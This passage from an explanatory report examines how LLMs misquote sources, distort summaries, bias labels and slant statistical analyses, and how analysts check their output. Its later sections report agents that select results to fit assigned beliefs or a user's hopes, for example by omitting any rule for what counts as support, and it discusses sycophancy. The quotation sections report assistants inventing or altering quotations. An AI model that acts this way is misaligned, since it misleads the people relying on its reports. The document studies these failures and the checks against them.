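
They also conclude that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt. NotebookLM's citations may well have helped, but the sample is too small to be sure. If all three tools were equally reliable, a gap at least as large as the one between 10 of 25 responses and 2 of 15 would appear by chance about 15 percent of the time. The kinds of error are better established than the rates, since all three tools dropped attributions and produced unsupported descriptions.

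Assistants may already have improved at separating opinion from fact. The EBU study compares answers that BBC journalists assessed in two rounds, one from December 2024 and the other from May and June 2025. The share of answers with significant problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12 to 3 percent.

### Summaries that change an investment view

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still lead its reader to a different decision than the source would. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when the reader is another LLM, as is increasingly common in automated investment research. They used 300 management discussions from quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. The documents came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, and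 covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025.

One LLM cut each text to 20 bullet points, about 4 percent of the original length. A second LLM read either the full text or the bullets and estimated the probabilities of three outcomes for the share's return over the next quarter: below −5 percent (bear), above 5 percent (bull) or in between (neutral). The researchers averaged three readings of each version and counted a flip when the most probable outcome differed between the summary and the full text. The three labels resemble sell, hold and buy recommendations but are narrower, because the researchers told the model to ignore the share price, the company's valuation and anything else outside the text.

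Some decisions would flip even without a summary, because the second model varies from run to run. To measure this baseline, Lee and colleagues had it reread the full texts. The table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped, averaged over two reading models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the plain summaries and those with qualifiers.

| What the model read | Quarterly reports | Earnings calls |
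|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| A plain summary | 31.5 | 24.9 |
| A summary written to keep qualifiers | 21.2 | 22.1 |
| The better-supported of two such summaries | 19.5 | 19.9 |

Plain summaries therefore added about 25 percentage points to the baseline for reports and 19 points for calls. Klement's (2026) investment newsletter article, *Flippin' heck*, gives higher baselines of about 11 and 9 percent, but for Gemini alone. With plain summaries, Gemini's decisions flipped in 33.0 percent of reports and 23.9 percent of calls, so the summaries added about 22 and 15 points. Klement makes the results sound more dramatic than they are by describing a flip as a change from buy to sell or the reverse, when a move from neutral to bull also counts.

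The main cause seems to be that the summaries leave out qualifiers. Lee and colleagues divided the reports into facts and labelled each one a headline, context that affects how to read a headline, or boilerplate. Context made up 25 percent of the facts in the reports but 9 percent in the plain summaries. When the researchers added the missing context back to summaries that had changed the model's decision, the model returned to its original decision in 37 percent of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts did so in 16 to 19 percent. For earnings calls the difference was smaller, 33 percent against 19 to 27 percent.

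On a call, for example, management at the defence company Lockheed Martin described Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, as an opportunity it could not yet quantify, and warned that the company might face further charges on older programmes. One summary of the call listed Golden Dome among the main new sources of growth and left out the warning. Gemini's assessment was neutral based on the full text but bullish based on this summary.

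The plain prompt demanded exactly one fact per bullet point, which probably encouraged the model to drop qualifiers. A prompt that asked it to keep the comparisons and caveats behind each point cut the flips by about a third for reports, but the improvement for earnings calls was small enough to be chance. Even in longer summaries, with 40 bullet points, the flip rate stayed well above the baseline.

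Lee and colleagues also tried having two models each write a summary, then having an agent search the source wherever the summaries disagreed and choose the one the source supported better. The agent could not edit the summaries, because in early trials its edits tended to remove context they had kept. This method did better than plain summaries, but its advantage over asking for qualifiers was not statistically significant.

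A flip isn't necessarily a mistake, because the judgment based on the full text may be wrong. Results from a commercial product that forecasts share returns provide some evidence that the plain summaries lost useful information. The product's forecasts correlated with actual returns 8.3 percent more strongly when it read the audited summaries than when it read the originals, and 23.8 percent more strongly than when it read plain summaries. These figures imply that the correlation was about 12 percent weaker with plain summaries than with the full text. The test covers only three quarters, so another period might give a different result.

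No human analysts took part, and both models used as readers are small and inexpensive. A stronger reader might be more cautious about a thin summary, but it could not account for a warning the summary left out.

### Why a quotation is different

A document can have many acceptable summaries, but a quotation from it must match the source word for word. Copy and paste does this perfectly because it copies the stored characters, whereas an LLM generates the words inside quotation marks the same way it generates the rest of its reply.

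If the source is in the prompt, the model can usually give each original word a very high probability, and it can reproduce long passages correctly. However, a familiar paraphrase may also be probable, and small risks of error add up over a long quotation. If a model had an independent 99.5 percent chance of copying each token correctly, a 30-token quotation would be exact 86 percent of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that has started to paraphrase will probably continue. If the source isn't in the prompt, the model has to reconstruct the words from what it learned in training.

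In May 2025 the BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, why refuse workers in Birmingham had gone on strike. Perplexity's answer quoted Sharon Graham, the leader of the Unite union, and cited a BBC article that contained her actual words. But it changed "can't afford" to "cannot withstand", "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", and "with no mitigation" to "without any compensation". The £8,000 figure in the sentence was correct, so someone who checked only the number would have found nothing wrong. The answer also attributed quotations to the union and the city council that did not appear in the cited articles and seem to be invented.

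Models can also merge different people's words. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had called them "a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. Canada's public broadcaster suspected that ChatGPT had taken the phrase from such reports.

### How often assistants misquote

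The BBC's February 2025 report, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, found that 13 percent of the quotations that assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article cited. BBC journalists reviewed 362 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in December 2024.

The EBU study, the second round of this research, covered 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers from the free versions of the same four assistants. Of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quotation, 12 percent had significant problems with the quotation's accuracy. The rate was 20 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for Copilot, which also quoted least often.

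The fall from 13 to 12 percent doesn't show that assistants improved, because the first figure is a share of quotations and the second is a share of answers, some of which contained several quotations. The second also leaves out problems that the journalists considered minor. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cites the October 2025 study, although newer models have replaced those the study tested. Both rounds tested assistants that searched the web for news, so an analyst who gives a current model one short document might see far fewer misquotations.

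Researchers who analyse interviews also need accurate quotations, because they present them as evidence for their findings, but less is known about how often LLMs misquote transcripts. *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (Gao, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes MindCoder, a tool that uses GPT-5 to group interview passages into themes and then checks the groups against the original text. Twelve people tried both MindCoder and Atlas.ti, an established program with AI features. Two outside experts found MindCoder's results more trustworthy, and users judged trust partly by whether they could trace a result back to the transcript. The comparison measured how trustworthy the results seemed, so it gives no error rate to compare with the BBC's.

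### False quotations in a book about truth

In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of reality. Five days later a reporter from *The New York Times* asked him for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Within two days of that, the newspaper had published a front-page story about quotations in the book that AI had made up. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says that 26 quotations did not hold up. One was a remark attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher that she had never made.

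Rosenbaum says he wrote the book himself and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, which he disclosed in the acknowledgments. He believes the AI "fixed" some quotations while he was editing. This is plausible, because a model asked to polish a page may also change the words inside quotation marks. But he is defending his own work, and his account doesn't establish how each of the 26 errors arose.

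Rosenbaum's book had more than 400 citations and went through five rounds of editing, with over 4,000 tracked changes. He says he and his editors caught the obvious errors, such as dead links and quotations with no source, but missed some errors that read well. He accepts that he should have caught them.

Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of AI mistakes at news organisations. The list can only include mistakes that somebody exposed, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are. A false reference also doesn't prove that someone used an LLM. Taylor & Francis, an academic publisher, withdrew an editorial whose authors could not explain how several fake references had got into it (Retraction Watch, *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references*, 2026).

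### Matching each quotation to its source

Ordinary software can check a quotation against its source without anyone having to judge whether it sounds right. The source must be available as text, so someone may first have to transcribe a recording or scan a book.

1. The software collects every passage in quotation marks, along with the source and speaker that the draft names.
2. It removes harmless differences, such as curly and straight apostrophes or line breaks, from both the quotation and the source.
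3. It searches the source for the exact words.
4. If it finds them, it shows the passage with the sentences around it. If not, it shows the most similar passage and highlights the differences.
5. A person corrects or removes any quotation that failed and confirms the speaker and context of the rest.

The second and third steps take only a few lines of Python:

```python
def tidy(text):
    text = text.replace("’", "'")
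    return " ".join(text.split())

tidy(quotation) in tidy(source)
```

The last line returns True for "The lamp took 12 days" and False for "The lamp took twelve days". If the writer has shortened a quotation with an ellipsis, the software should check each part separately and confirm that the parts appear in the right order.

This check would have flagged Perplexity's version of Sharon Graham's words immediately. It could probably have caught many of the false quotations in *The Future of Truth*, wherever Rosenbaum had the source as text. The quotation from the anonymous DARPA researcher would have failed at the first step because there was no source to search.

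A quotation can be wrong even when it links to its source. Perplexity changed Graham's words while linking to the article that contained the real ones. In the EBU study, 31 percent of answers had significant sourcing problems, including claims that the cited page did not support.

### Letting software insert the words

Matching quotations against the source text finds bad ones after the model has written them. A safer design has the model choose the passage and software copy the words.

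1. Software divides the source into numbered sentences and stores the speaker, date and page of each.
2. The model receives the numbered text and the request. It returns only the numbers of the sentences it wants to quote, without writing out the words.
3. The software checks that each number exists, then copies the sentence from the stored source and adds the speaker and page.
4. A person checks that the sentence supports the point it accompanies.

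In the interview about the lamp, the sentence about ordering again is number 3. The model might write that the customer would return if delivery improved and cite sentence 3, and the software would insert "I'd order again, but only if you fix that." If the model cited sentence 7, the software would report an error, because the transcript has only three sentences. The design therefore exposes invented quotations, which normally go unnoticed.

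The model can still pick the wrong sentence. If it returned a 2, the reader would see a real remark about the lamp taking 12 days, which doesn't support the claim about ordering again. The copied words would also repeat any error in the stored text. If speech recognition software had transcribed the customer's "12 days" as "20 days", the quotation would contain the mistake.

A weaker version of this approach is to ask the model for the exact sentence and its page number, which researchers cited by Gao and colleagues recommend for analysing interviews. The page number helps the reader find the passage, but the model still generates the words, so each quotation also needs to be matched against the source.

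### When an exact quotation misleads

Both methods would accept "I'd order again" as a quotation from the customer. The words are exact, but without the rest of the sentence they suggest a satisfied customer. Inserting whole sentences prevents this cut, but a qualifier may also come a sentence or a page later, so the reviewer needs to see the surrounding text.

A language model can quote a source's words correctly but attribute them to the wrong person. ChatGPT said Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had described a minerals deal as "balanced and fair", although the source correctly attributed the phrase to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Searching the source for the quoted words alone would not have caught the error, but software that stored the speaker with each sentence would have supplied the right name.

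Even an exact quotation can mislead if its source is satirical or out of date. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news, and slightly altered the wording. Copilot cited a BBC article from 2006 to support a claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way.

Rosenbaum's account of the false quotations in his book includes another misleading one. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply as a quotation credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". He may have copied it exactly, but ChatGPT's replies aren't statements by OpenAI.

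## Bias in the choices an LLM makes during an analysis

A model's decision that a customer comment is positive, or that an average should leave out returned orders, can't be checked word for word against a source the way a quotation can. Errors in these choices are most harmful when they tend in the same direction.

### Random error and bias

Suppose a company samples 10,000 customer comments, half of them positive, and an LLM labels each one positive or negative. If it mislabels 10 percent of each group, the 500 errors in each direction cancel out and the measured share of positive comments is still 50 percent. If it mislabels 10 percent of the positive comments but none of the negative ones, the measured share falls to 45 percent. The second set of labels is more accurate overall, at 95 percent against 90, but gives a worse estimate of the share.

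Statisticians split the error of an estimate into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Variance measures how much the estimate would scatter from one sample to the next. With 10,000 comments, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 0.5 percentage points, so a bias of 5 points is ten standard errors. The mean squared error is 0.25 with the two-way errors and about 25.25 with the one-way errors. Labelling a million comments would cut the variance to 0.0025, but the squared bias would still be 25.

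The two-way errors cancelled only because half the comments were positive. If the LLM recognises a share r of the positive comments and wrongly marks a share f of the negative ones as positive, a true share θ becomes

measured share = rθ + f(1 − θ)

If a labeller misses 10 percent of the items in a category and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, a true share of 20 percent appears as 26 percent. Errors can distort the measured share of rare categories even more. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a category that covers 0.1 percent of items. A labeller that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest makes the category look almost twice as common as it is. Someone who knows r and f can solve the formula for θ and correct the 45 percent to 50, but only if those rates hold for the whole dataset.

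### Conclusions drawn from LLM labels

Researchers often compare labels between groups, and even random errors affect these comparisons. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), random errors mostly weaken the associations a researcher observes, while systematic errors can also distort averages and change their interpretation.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patient records to test whether a new drug caused more adverse events than an older one. The true effect was 1.0 on the scale of the paper's statistical model. The paper compared three imaginary labellers.

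| Labeller's errors | Accuracy (%) | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 15% of all labels | 85.0 | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of events on the new drug, 1% on the old | 93.6 | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of events on the new drug, 30% on the old | 93.8 | 1.43 |

Of the three labellers, the least accurate came closest to the drug's true risk. The other two were very similar to each other in accuracy, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

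Yang and Wang had eight LLMs rescore essays from a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils. With the original human scores, the programme's effect on writing about social studies was 0.44. The scores from all eight models also showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores agreed best with the human ones did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. In a second study, on Russian state television, changing the model could reverse the finding that officials were more likely to get credit for good economic news.

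*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, September 2025) is the largest test of this kind. It used 13 million labels from 18 models to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's, and compared each conclusion with the one that human labels gave. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time and the smallest about half the time, usually by missing a real difference. The models came from the GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma families, so these rates are dated. The rates also depend on which hypotheses the researchers chose, because mistakes were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance.

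A researcher could also exploit this variation deliberately. Baumann and colleagues found that choosing among the tested models and a few paraphrases of the prompt could produce a false positive for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where no real difference existed.

A model can get a total right while mislabelling many of the individual items. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) reports an audit of three open models, one of which, Zephyr, put the share of hateful tweets in a test set at 43.0 percent, exactly the true figure. It had missed 31.6 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9 percent of the others, and the two errors cancelled out. On tweets about abortion, all three models labelled too few as opposed (28 to 44 percent, against a true share of 67.5 percent) and too many as neutral. None of the four prompts Kotte tried fixed these errors across all the models. The models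 have only seven billion parameters each, so current leading models may do much better.

The standard remedy is to have experts label a random sample and use their labels to correct the LLM's results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests labeling 5 to 10 percent of the material. If experts label 500 of the 10,000 comments and find 50 percent positive, while the LLM found 45 percent positive in the same 500, the company can add 5 points to the LLM's overall figure. The corrected figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with 2.2 points for an estimate based on the 500 expert labels alone.

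*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes more general versions of this correction for regressions. They make the margin of error accurate but wider, so some real effects go undetected. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

### Labels of people

Labelling errors can also distort comparisons between social groups. Researchers who study representation often infer people's race or gender from their names. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested this method on North Carolina voters, who report their own race when they register. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or answered "Unknown" for half of the voters, and was right about 89.3 percent of those it labelled. An older specialised tool was right about 90.0 percent of those same labelled voters, so the LLM's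 apparent advantage came from skipping hard names.

Labels were missing more often for older Black voters, which made Black voters look younger than they were. With Haiku's labels, the estimated age gap between White and Black voters was 6.0 years larger than the true gap of 4.3 years. Filling in the missing labels with another tool removed only part of this bias.

Wrong race labels also mix the groups together. The true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was about 53 percentage points, but every tool that assigned one race per person, whether an LLM or an older tool, understated it by 36 to 65 percent, which would put it at 19 to 34 points. A statistical method that used probabilities of race, and accounted for party registration when estimating them, came within about one point of the true gap.

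LLMs can sometimes reduce social bias. The usual method of inferring voters' race combines surname with home address, and it more often mistakes Black and Hispanic voters for White if they live in richer neighbourhoods. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found that LLM labels gave more accurate estimates of racial gaps than that method on outcomes tied to geography. Both studies tested labels, not summaries. A summary of case files could have a similar bias if it left out one group's problems more often than another's, and this would be harder to measure because there would be no wrong labels to count.

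### Many analysts, human and artificial

Labelling is only one of the choices in an analysis. A specification is the full set of choices that define one statistical analysis, including its variables, exclusions and model. Competent analysts given the same data often choose different specifications.

In a 2018 study, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, or from slightly lower odds for darker-skinned players to almost three times the odds. In a 2022 study, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The organisers catalogued the teams' choices but could not explain 95.2 percent of the variation in their results.

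LLM agents also disagree when they analyze the same data. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data on a large US stock fund and six questions about the market. When asked how trading volume had changed, some agents measured it in dollars and others in shares. That choice explained 95 percent of the variation in their answers, presumably because the fund's price had risen over the decade. Both measures are defensible, so a reader who saw only one report would have no reason to object. The agents explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had in an earlier, similar study.

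Analysts can disagree in this way without being biased. If they chose between dollars and shares at random, their errors would partly cancel over many studies. Bias arises when something other than the evidence, such as an analyst's existing beliefs, sways the choice.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou tested this in July 2026 by giving AI agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions: the effects of immigration on attitudes to welfare, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance of gut bacteria on body mass. For each question, 20 agents received a paragraph stating one view and 20 received a paragraph stating the opposite. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and were told to analyse the data rigorously. None were told to reach a particular result.

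Each agent worked in ten rounds. It ran ten specifications per round, saw the results and decided what to try next. At the end it chose one of its 100 specifications as its main finding.

Agents with opposing beliefs reported different results on all four questions. On immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 of the human teams, whose views on immigration were known. For each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the estimated change in welfare support differed by 2.8 percentage points between teams with opposing views. It differed by 2.0 points between the agents, or 72 percent of the human gap before rounding. Shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years removed any real relationship, but a gap of 0.8 points remained between the agents, so their choices must have produced it.

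Another AI model reviewed the 160 final reports and passed 137 of them, or 86 percent. The results above include only reports that passed. In a sample of 40, a majority of three human experts passed 78 percent. The experts often disagreed with each other, which weakens this evidence, but it suggests that most of the slanted results did not depend on an obvious mistake. Reviewers saw a description of the chosen specification but not the other 99, so they could judge whether it was reasonable, but not why the agent had preferred it.

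### Exploration and selection

The agents' logs show bias entering at two stages. The first is exploration, when the agents choose which specifications to try. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in round one, but the gap between their results grew in later rounds.

On immigration, specifications that used the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative effects, while those that used recent arrivals tended to give positive ones. Agents with pro-immigration instructions used recent arrivals more often. When a simple model gave a negative effect, an anti-immigration agent accepted it as a finding, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them. Either response can be good practice, but asking for more controls only when the result is unwelcome creates bias.

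In the second stage, selection, the agents choose which result to report. On every question, their final choices fit their assigned beliefs better than the average specification in their last round did.

Selection alone can have a large effect, even when nobody uses a faulty method. Suppose the estimates from all reasonable specifications form a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. An analyst who tries 100 specifications at random and reports one at random will report zero on average. One who reports the highest estimate will average about 2.5 points, and one who reports the lowest will average about −2.5. If exploration has already moved these last two analysts' estimates half a point in the direction each prefers, the gap between their reports grows from 5 points to 6.

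### Why another study found no shift in the estimates

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result a month earlier on the same immigration question. The team ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each with and without an opening statement that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate barely changed for either agent, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Claude Code judged the hypothesis supported in two of 20 runs without the stated belief and five of 20 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

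The two experiments differed in several ways that probably matter.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Opposing beliefs | One belief against none |
| Reminder of the belief | Every round | None after the opening |
| Plan | Revised after each set of results | Written before any analysis |
| Outcomes | Agent's choice | All six required |
| Result counted | One chosen by the agent | Average over all its models |

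Averaging over every model largely removes selection, and a plan written in advance limits exploration. Agents were also told not to tune their results. In the July experiment, by contrast, agents given the pro-immigration instructions were told to "approach empirical analysis from this perspective", which requires more than holding a belief. Comparing one belief with none should also produce a smaller gap than comparing two opposing beliefs.

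In the first round of the July experiment, before the agents had seen any results, their beliefs made almost no difference, which fits this explanation. Freedom to choose the outcome is probably not the main cause, because the gap persisted when Miao and colleagues fixed in advance what every agent had to estimate. They also found a similar gap with Codex running GPT-5.4, so the choice of Claude Sonnet doesn't explain it either. But neither study ran the direct test, which would compare agents that had a written plan with otherwise identical agents that had none.

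Alizadeh and colleagues found a much larger effect when they told agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then reported that the hypothesis was supported in 18 of 20 runs instead of two, although its estimates changed little. It mostly did this by omitting from its plan any rule for what would count as support. At least ten of the 12 runs without such a rule ended in a finding of support. Codex's count rose only from three runs to five. Someone who read only Claude Code's conclusions would have been misled, even though there was little wrong with its regression tables.

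### Agreement with the user

When a user asks for supporting results, a model provides them partly because it is following instructions. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model goes along with users at the expense of accuracy or candour, but Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that the term has no consistent definition. It covers accepting a user's false claim, praising excessively and holding back criticism. In data work, sycophancy matters most when what the user hopes to find changes the analysis. If a manager says that average order value must have held up, a model might keep the returned order C and report 100, when it would otherwise have left the order out and reported 75.

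Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested how much pressure a prompt must apply to bias a model's analysis. They ran four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost 5,000 times on three datasets, one of them the red-card data. Some prompts called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, some asked for specifications that supported it, and the strongest openly encouraged a search for significant results.

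Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible changed the conclusions only modestly. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the strongest request for support than with the most sceptical prompt, depending on the dataset. This agrees with Alizadeh and colleagues' finding that an instruction to find support matters much more than a passing remark about what someone believes. Repeated reminders, as in the July experiment, may have an intermediate effect.

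Bertran and colleagues also used an AI auditor that read each agent's full record of work, including the intermediate results. It rejected 57 percent of runs under the strongest request and 23 percent under neutral wording. The auditor caught much of the selective searching, but the runs it accepted still differed by prompt. An auditor with the full record is more likely to catch selection than a reviewer who sees only the final specification.

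### Fixing the specification in advance

The most direct remedy is to settle the choices before anyone sees a result. For the average order value, this means writing down whether returned orders count, which dates apply and how to treat blanks. The manager's hopes for a particular figure then can't affect the calculation.

The plan has to be detailed. Bertran and colleagues told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, and the agents still reached conflicting conclusions. When they instead gave the agents one human team's documented specification from the red-card study, the estimates clustered around that team's result.

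Even a published methods section leaves many choices open. Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to reproduce 72 figures from an earlier immigration paper. Given only the description of the methods, the agents exactly matched at most about 1 percent of the figures, though they usually got the direction and significance right. They matched every figure when given the original code. Code is therefore a much better record of a specification than prose. A plan should also state which results would support the hypothesis and which would not.

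A fixed plan prevents choosing a method after seeing the results, but it doesn't make the planned method right. Some problems appear only once the data arrive, so analysts need a way to depart from the plan openly.

### Running many analyses

Another approach, called multiverse analysis, is to run every reasonable specification and report the whole range of results. This used to take a lot of work. The human study that Gao and Xiao imitated took about 27 person-years, while their 150 agents finished in about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

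Gao and Xiao then built a system in which one agent lists the possible choices, another rejects the invalid ones before seeing any estimates, a third runs the rest and a fourth checks the work. They applied it to ten published studies by human researchers. The main results usually kept their direction, but the share of valid specifications in which they also stayed statistically significant ranged from 0 to 78 percent. In five of the ten papers, the researchers had described a result as robust when their own data didn't support that. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) extends the approach to 324 finance papers and likewise fixes the list of specifications before any agent estimates an alternative.

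The range of many runs is more useful than their average. For k independent runs, the mean squared error of the average is bias² + variance/k, so adding runs reduces only the variance term. The 20 scripts by Perrett and colleagues shared mistakes that averaging would not remove. Agents may also agree for bad reasons. When Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five top-rated reports, the estimates moved much closer together, largely because the agents copied the reports' methods. Written reviews from other AI agents had hardly changed the spread.

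Lists of choices can also be incomplete. Balaji and colleagues note that about a third of 1,120 decisions recovered from the runs by Bertran and colleagues did not fit the categories prepared for them.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. The familiar p-value holds the analysis fixed and asks how often random variation in the data would produce a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The m-value holds the data fixed and varies the analysis. If t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of a specification drawn at random from the reasonable ones, then

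m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

Suppose agents run 1,000 reasonable specifications and only 15 of them, or 1.5 percent, give a result at least as high as the reported one. The m-value is then 0.03. A result in the middle of the range has an m-value close to 1. If researchers picked reasonable specifications at random, about 5 percent of their results would have an m-value below 0.05.

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues spent about $100 building the comparison set from 4,392 specifications by agents given pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral instructions. They then placed 897 results from the 42 human teams within it. Of these human results, 13.5 percent had an m-value below 0.05. The share was 40 percent among the statistically significant human results, compared with 16.7 percent among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of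 substantial selective reporting by people.

That may be right, but some extreme human results could also come from ordinary mistakes. The agents' specifications had to pass a review, which also led to repairs, while Miao and colleagues describe no such screening of the human results. About 20 percent of the human specifications also used types of model that the agents never tried.

An m-value depends on who or what generated the comparison set. An expert who knows that most analysts mishandle a variable could get a small m-value for the only correct analysis. If every agent made the same mistake, a wrong result could look typical. A small m-value is a good reason to ask why someone chose that specification, but it isn't by itself evidence that the result is false.

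People and agents therefore have much the same problem, though its severity varies by measure. The gap between opposing agents' immigration estimates was smaller than the human gap, but the gap in statistical significance was about nine times larger. Agents also make the search much cheaper and faster, running 100 specifications for about $1.68 in 15 minutes. But people rarely record the analyses they discard, while an agent's logs can preserve all 100 so that others can see what it left out.

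## How analysts check LLM output and how many errors they catch

Logs of discarded analyses are useful only if somebody reads them. Analysts can check an LLM's figure in many ways, from glancing at the answer to redoing the calculation, which takes as long as the original work. The quicker checks miss many silent errors.

### Five checks for one figure

An analyst would normally start with the quickest check and move on to more thorough ones if the figure matters or looks odd. The table applies five checks to the average order value, ordered from quickest to most thorough.

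| Check | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility and range | An impossible average, such as 1,000 | A wrong average of ordinary size, such as 116.67 |
| Spot check of a few rows | Errors that affect many rows | Rare errors, duplicated rows and missing rows |
| Reading the code | Wrong formulas, filters and joins | Facts about the data that the code doesn't show |
| Reconciliation with a known total | Rows lost or counted twice | Errors that leave the total unchanged |
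| Re-derivation from the source data | Almost any error in the calculation | Wrong source data, or a misreading that both calculations share |

An average must fall between the smallest and largest values, which are 50 and 150 for the three orders. The six silent errors described earlier produced averages from 75 to 116.67, so a range check would have passed all of them. It is better at catching impossible values, such as a delivery date before the order date.

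A spot check compares a few rows of the output with the source. If a share p of the rows is wrong and the analyst checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong row is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2 percent of rows are wrong, an analyst who checks 20 rows has only a 33 percent chance of finding an error, and would have to check 149 rows for a 95 percent chance. Duplicated rows pass a spot check because each copy matches the source. To find missing rows, the analyst has to pick rows from the source and look for them in the output.

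Analysts can read the code to see how a figure was calculated, but they have to know the data to judge whether the calculation is right. The join that produced 116.67 looks correct to someone who doesn't know that one order can have several line items. Code that counts a blank as zero is correct if a blank means no sale, but wrong if nobody recorded the value.

Reconciliation can miss a mistake in how the rows are grouped. If a program assigns order A to the wrong region, both regional averages may be wrong while the company's total is still 300.

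Re-derivation, or recomputing the figure from the source data, is the most thorough check if done independently. Rerunning the LLM's query repeats any error in its join. Two people who both count the returned order C will also agree on 100, even if the company's definition excludes returns.

Several imperfect checks can work well together. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, used GPT-4o to collect measurements of crystals from published papers. Automatic checks stopped 402 of 816 candidate values. The team then compared 112 of the accepted values with a reference compiled by hand and found 30 defective. Further simple checks, mostly rules about which values a crystal's symmetry allows, caught 21 of the 30. These rules need no outside figures, just as an analyst can check a column of percentages by seeing whether it adds up to 100.

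In an earlier run of the same system, nearly half of the wrong records contained the right number under the wrong label or condition. A range check will usually miss this kind of error. Manoj and colleagues tested their full set of checks on simulated data with known errors. The checks found 81 percent of the errors, and 85 percent of the values they flagged were wrong. Before any cleaning, 89 percent of the 20 largest values in the simulated data were errors, so it makes sense for an analyst with little time to check the extreme values first.

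### From the procedure to the data

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) observed how professionals combine such checks. They recruited 22 people with data-analysis experience at a large software company, including program managers, engineers and a finance manager. Participants reviewed analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a GPT-4-era tool that writes and runs code. They could see the tool's explanation, code and intermediate tables. The researchers deliberately chose mostly requests that the tool had got wrong.

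Analysts usually began by asking what the AI had done, and they followed at least part of its procedure in 44 of the 52 reviews. Once they noticed a possible problem, they often checked whether the numbers in the data made sense. Fifteen of the 22 analysts did this at least once.

Participants caught several errors by comparing the output with what they already expected. One thought 2,800 flights a day into a single city "felt like a lot". Another saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. The finance manager wanted to check whether a set of percentages added up to 100. Participants often noticed errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions clearly. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI wrongly treated a column named "2021" as each hotel's rank in that year, but it listed this as an assumption in its explanation.

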